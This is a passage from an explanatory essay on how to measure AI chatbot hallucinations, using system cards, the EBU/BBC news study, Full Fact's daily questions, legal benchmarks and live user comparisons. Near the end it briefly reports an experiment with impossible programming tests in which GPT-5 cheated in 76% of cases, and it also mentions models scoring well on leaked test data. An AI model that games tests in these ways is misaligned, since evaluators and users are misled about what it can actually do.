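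The May and August reductions in errors on high-stakes prompts, 52.5% and 60%, can be combined only if the prompts and grader stayed the same. In that case, about 19% of the original errors would remain. But OpenAI cautions elsewhere in the August card that its datasets and graders change over time.

The main hallucination test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses only conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, particularly at low reasoning settings. It also checked whether Astra repeated the error that a user had reported. Fixing known mistakes helps anyone who asks similar questions, but the result is only weak evidence about mistakes that nobody has reported.

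Results on difficult prompts can also be poor predictors of how a model behaves in live use. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with users, and is investigating the difference. Those tests concern safe responses, not factual errors, but a gain on difficult factual prompts could likewise fail to carry over to ordinary use.

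### The EBU and BBC study of news answers

Independent auditors can't see private conversations, but they can ask the products questions that people ask. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a large study of this kind, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In the study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 core questions from their audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected the answers in late May and early June 2025, and journalists assessed 2,709 of them.

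| Share of answers with a significant issue | |
|---|---|
| Any issue | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including direct quotes | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |

The 45% that press reports often quote includes answers that gave no sources or left out important context, so it isn't a hallucination rate. The 20% for accuracy problems is closer to one, but it leaves out some hallucinations because journalists classed claims that the cited source didn't support as sourcing problems.

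Gemini also raised the overall rate considerably. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, while the other three products ranged from 30% to 37%. Without Gemini, the average would have been about 34%. Most of its issues were with sourcing, which was a problem in 72% of its answers.

Hallucination benchmarks would not have predicted that ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released before the study, led both versions of SimpleQA, and Gemini 2.5 Flash came second on Google's own grounding test. The free Gemini app may have used a different model, and the study tested the whole product, including its search system and how it displays links. Users also get the whole product, so they may not learn much from a good score for the model alone.

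The EBU found some improvement since an earlier BBC study. Among answers assessed by the BBC, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Assistants refused 0.5% of all questions, down from 3%, so the improvement didn't come from refusing more questions.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because the second-round sample was small and the questions and set-up changed. With four assistants and 30 questions, the BBC had at most 120 core answers in the second round, so the 95% margin of error on its 37% figure is about 9 percentage points either way. The BBC ran its first round in December 2024 and gave the assistants access to its website, according to Tech.co's *Study*. For the second, the broadcasters developed a new set of core questions, used the assistants' free versions and told them to use the broadcaster's material where possible.

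Results depend heavily on which questions are asked. In one case, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Replacing a few questions about fast-moving stories with questions about settled facts could therefore improve the results even if the models had not improved.

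The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because they compete with assistants for audiences and the EBU (2025) is pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, reports that reviewers didn't know which assistant had written each answer. This protects the ranking against favouritism, but reviewers could still have marked all four assistants harshly.

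The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, which would help separate progress from changes in the news. It doesn't appear to have published a new round by July 2026, when it was still citing the 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

Comparing the EBU's results with other audits doesn't show whether chatbots got better or worse. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) reported on a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. That is higher than the EBU's 20%, but Forum AI counted any factual error while the EBU counted significant issues, and the studies covered different topics and products.

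Even the ranking of the products depends on the subject. When the British consumer organisation Which? tested them on money questions, Gemini had the highest accuracy score, 67%, and Perplexity the joint lowest, 58%. In the EBU study, Gemini was the worst of the four and Perplexity the best. Which? also found errors that tests of settled facts would miss, such as using tax rates that had changed in October 2024 and referring to a pensions service that no longer exists.

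### Full Fact's daily questions

Most auditors ask each question once or over a short period, so they can miss answers that change. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks for its Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark. The first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, covers the answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and asylum support. Staff annotated the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

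The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, a chatbot gave clearly inconsistent answers. The Open Data Institute also found high levels of inconsistency when it tested language models on questions about British public services.

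Such changes make one-day comparisons between releases unreliable. Suppose a chatbot answers each of 22 questions correctly on 80% of days, and its errors are independent. It would average between 17 and 18 correct answers, but its scores on two different days could differ by five, which a developer could mistake for progress. Asking the questions every day for ten weeks removes much of this noise, though 22 questions are still too few to represent what people ask.

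Full Fact plans further reports over the next year. They could provide a record of how the same products answer the same questions across several releases, which the EBU study lacks. However, Full Fact has published the questions and its reference answers, so developers could train on them and a chatbot that searches the web could find them.

The second risk has affected other tests. In *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter cites research by Han and colleagues in which some models' scores fell by 15% when the researchers blocked a website that hosted test data. Full Fact could guard against this by adding unpublished questions to each round and reporting the results for those questions separately.

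### Legal work and invented citations

An invented fact can make an otherwise good piece of professional work useless. Version 1.1 of Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal tasks, gives no credit for a task if the answer contains a material hallucination. This is closer to how a client would judge legal advice than averaging over hundreds of claims.

A higher score under such a rule can still come entirely from better legal work, as in this invented example.

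| Invented figures | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done well, ignoring hallucinations | 50% | 70% |
| Share of those with a material hallucination | 20% | 20% |
| Tasks that earn credit | 40% | 56% |

The new model earns credit on 56% of the tasks, up from 40% for the old one, but its good work contains a hallucination just as often. Without the rule, the scores are 70% and 50%, so 80% of each model's good work is free of hallucinations. A reader who saw only the scores with the rule couldn't tell whether the model had become more truthful or just better at law.

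Court filings provide evidence from work that people submitted. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers whose filings in a suit against the airline Avianca cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. Since then, judges in many countries have dealt with similar filings, and the legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of their decisions. The database has grown quickly, and critics sometimes take its growth as evidence that models are not improving.

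The count can't show that, because it depends on how many people use AI, how carefully they check its output, and how often somebody notices and records an invented citation. The next example, also hypothetical, shows how much these factors can matter.

| Invented figures | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 2% | 1% |
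| Filings with an invented citation | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share that somebody notices and records | 10% | 30% |
| Cases on the list | 20 | 300 |

The list is 15 times as long even though the error rate has halved. A falling count would be just as hard to interpret, because judges might have stopped writing about a familiar problem or lawyers might have started checking citations more carefully.

Researchers could estimate an error rate from a random sample of filings, since they can look up every cited case. They would also need to know which filings involved AI and which model the lawyer used. Even then, the error rate would reflect both the model's mistakes and the lawyer's checking. Existing cases of hallucinations in filings show that some get past people with a professional duty to catch them.

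### Why users may see as many errors as before

Even if a model improves, the errors that reach users may not fall by the same amount, because people may bring harder questions to a model they find more capable. Suppose an old model is wrong on 2% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones, and 10% of the questions it gets are hard. Its overall error rate is 3.8%. A new model halves both rates, but 40% of the questions it gets are hard. Its overall error rate is 4.6%, which is higher than the old model's even though the new model is better on both kinds of question.

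For this reason, a test with fixed prompts and a count of errors in current use can give opposite results and both be right, because the test compares the models fairly and the count reflects what people now experience.

Search lowers the overall error rate on many tests, but it also changes which errors people see. A model that searches can choose a bad source, misread a good one or cite the wrong page. Even with search, about half of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims on HalluHard's research questions lacked support from their sources.

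In one example from the EBU study, Gemini made several errors that a short test of recall would not reveal. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as a serious source, altered a quotation from it and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information.

Greater trust can also offset an improvement if it leads users to catch fewer errors. If an assistant makes 10 errors in 100 answers and its users catch half, 5 get through. If a better version makes 6 errors but users catch only one in ten, an average of 5.4 get through. It is uncertain whether this happens in practice. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, and that 44% of those users trust the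 news they get, compared with 17% of non-users.

The same article reports that 4% of respondents regularly click through from chatbots to original sources. Most respondents don't use chatbots for news, so the share among users could be much higher. The survey also doesn't show that people check less as models improve, so the effect of trust is plausible but not established.

### Measuring impact on users

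Reiter argues that researchers should measure AI's effects on actual users, because models can do well on benchmarks in ways that don't predict how useful they are. He cites an experiment with programming tests that no honest program could pass, in which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases. Better benchmarks would help, but he doubts that many people will build them, because academics get little credit for careful evaluation and companies treat scores as marketing. An experiment with actual users could test, for instance, whether programmers become more productive with an AI tool, but Reiter acknowledges that such experiments are very rare.

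His argument is persuasive about what matters in the end, but measuring impact is slow, among other problems. The EBU collected its answers by early June 2025 and published the results in October. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August, so part of the study described a product that had already changed. A benchmark can produce results for a new model within days of its release.

Field data are also usually private and hard to compare. OpenAI can sample ChatGPT conversations, but outsiders can't, and users of different assistants may ask different questions. Productivity is a poor substitute for a count of hallucinations, since a tool could save a lawyer several hours a week and still insert an invented case into one brief a year.

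A developer could avoid several of these problems by randomly assigning users to the old or the new model during the same weeks. Both models would get questions of about the same difficulty, with the same search tools and the same news. Outside experts could mark a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them, under rules that protect users' privacy. Full Fact reports that the head of Microsoft AI sees broad agreement in the industry on independent auditors with access to companies' systems, though he was speaking about safety in general.

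Auditors would need about 3,200 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 8% in the share of answers with an error. At 20 minutes per answer, checking them would take more than 2,000 hours of expert time for one pair of releases. Auditors could reduce this time by having an automatic grader screen the answers first, provided that they also checked a random sample of those it passed. OpenAI already runs live comparisons of this kind, as its sycophancy results show, but they mainly lack a factuality measure and access for outsiders.
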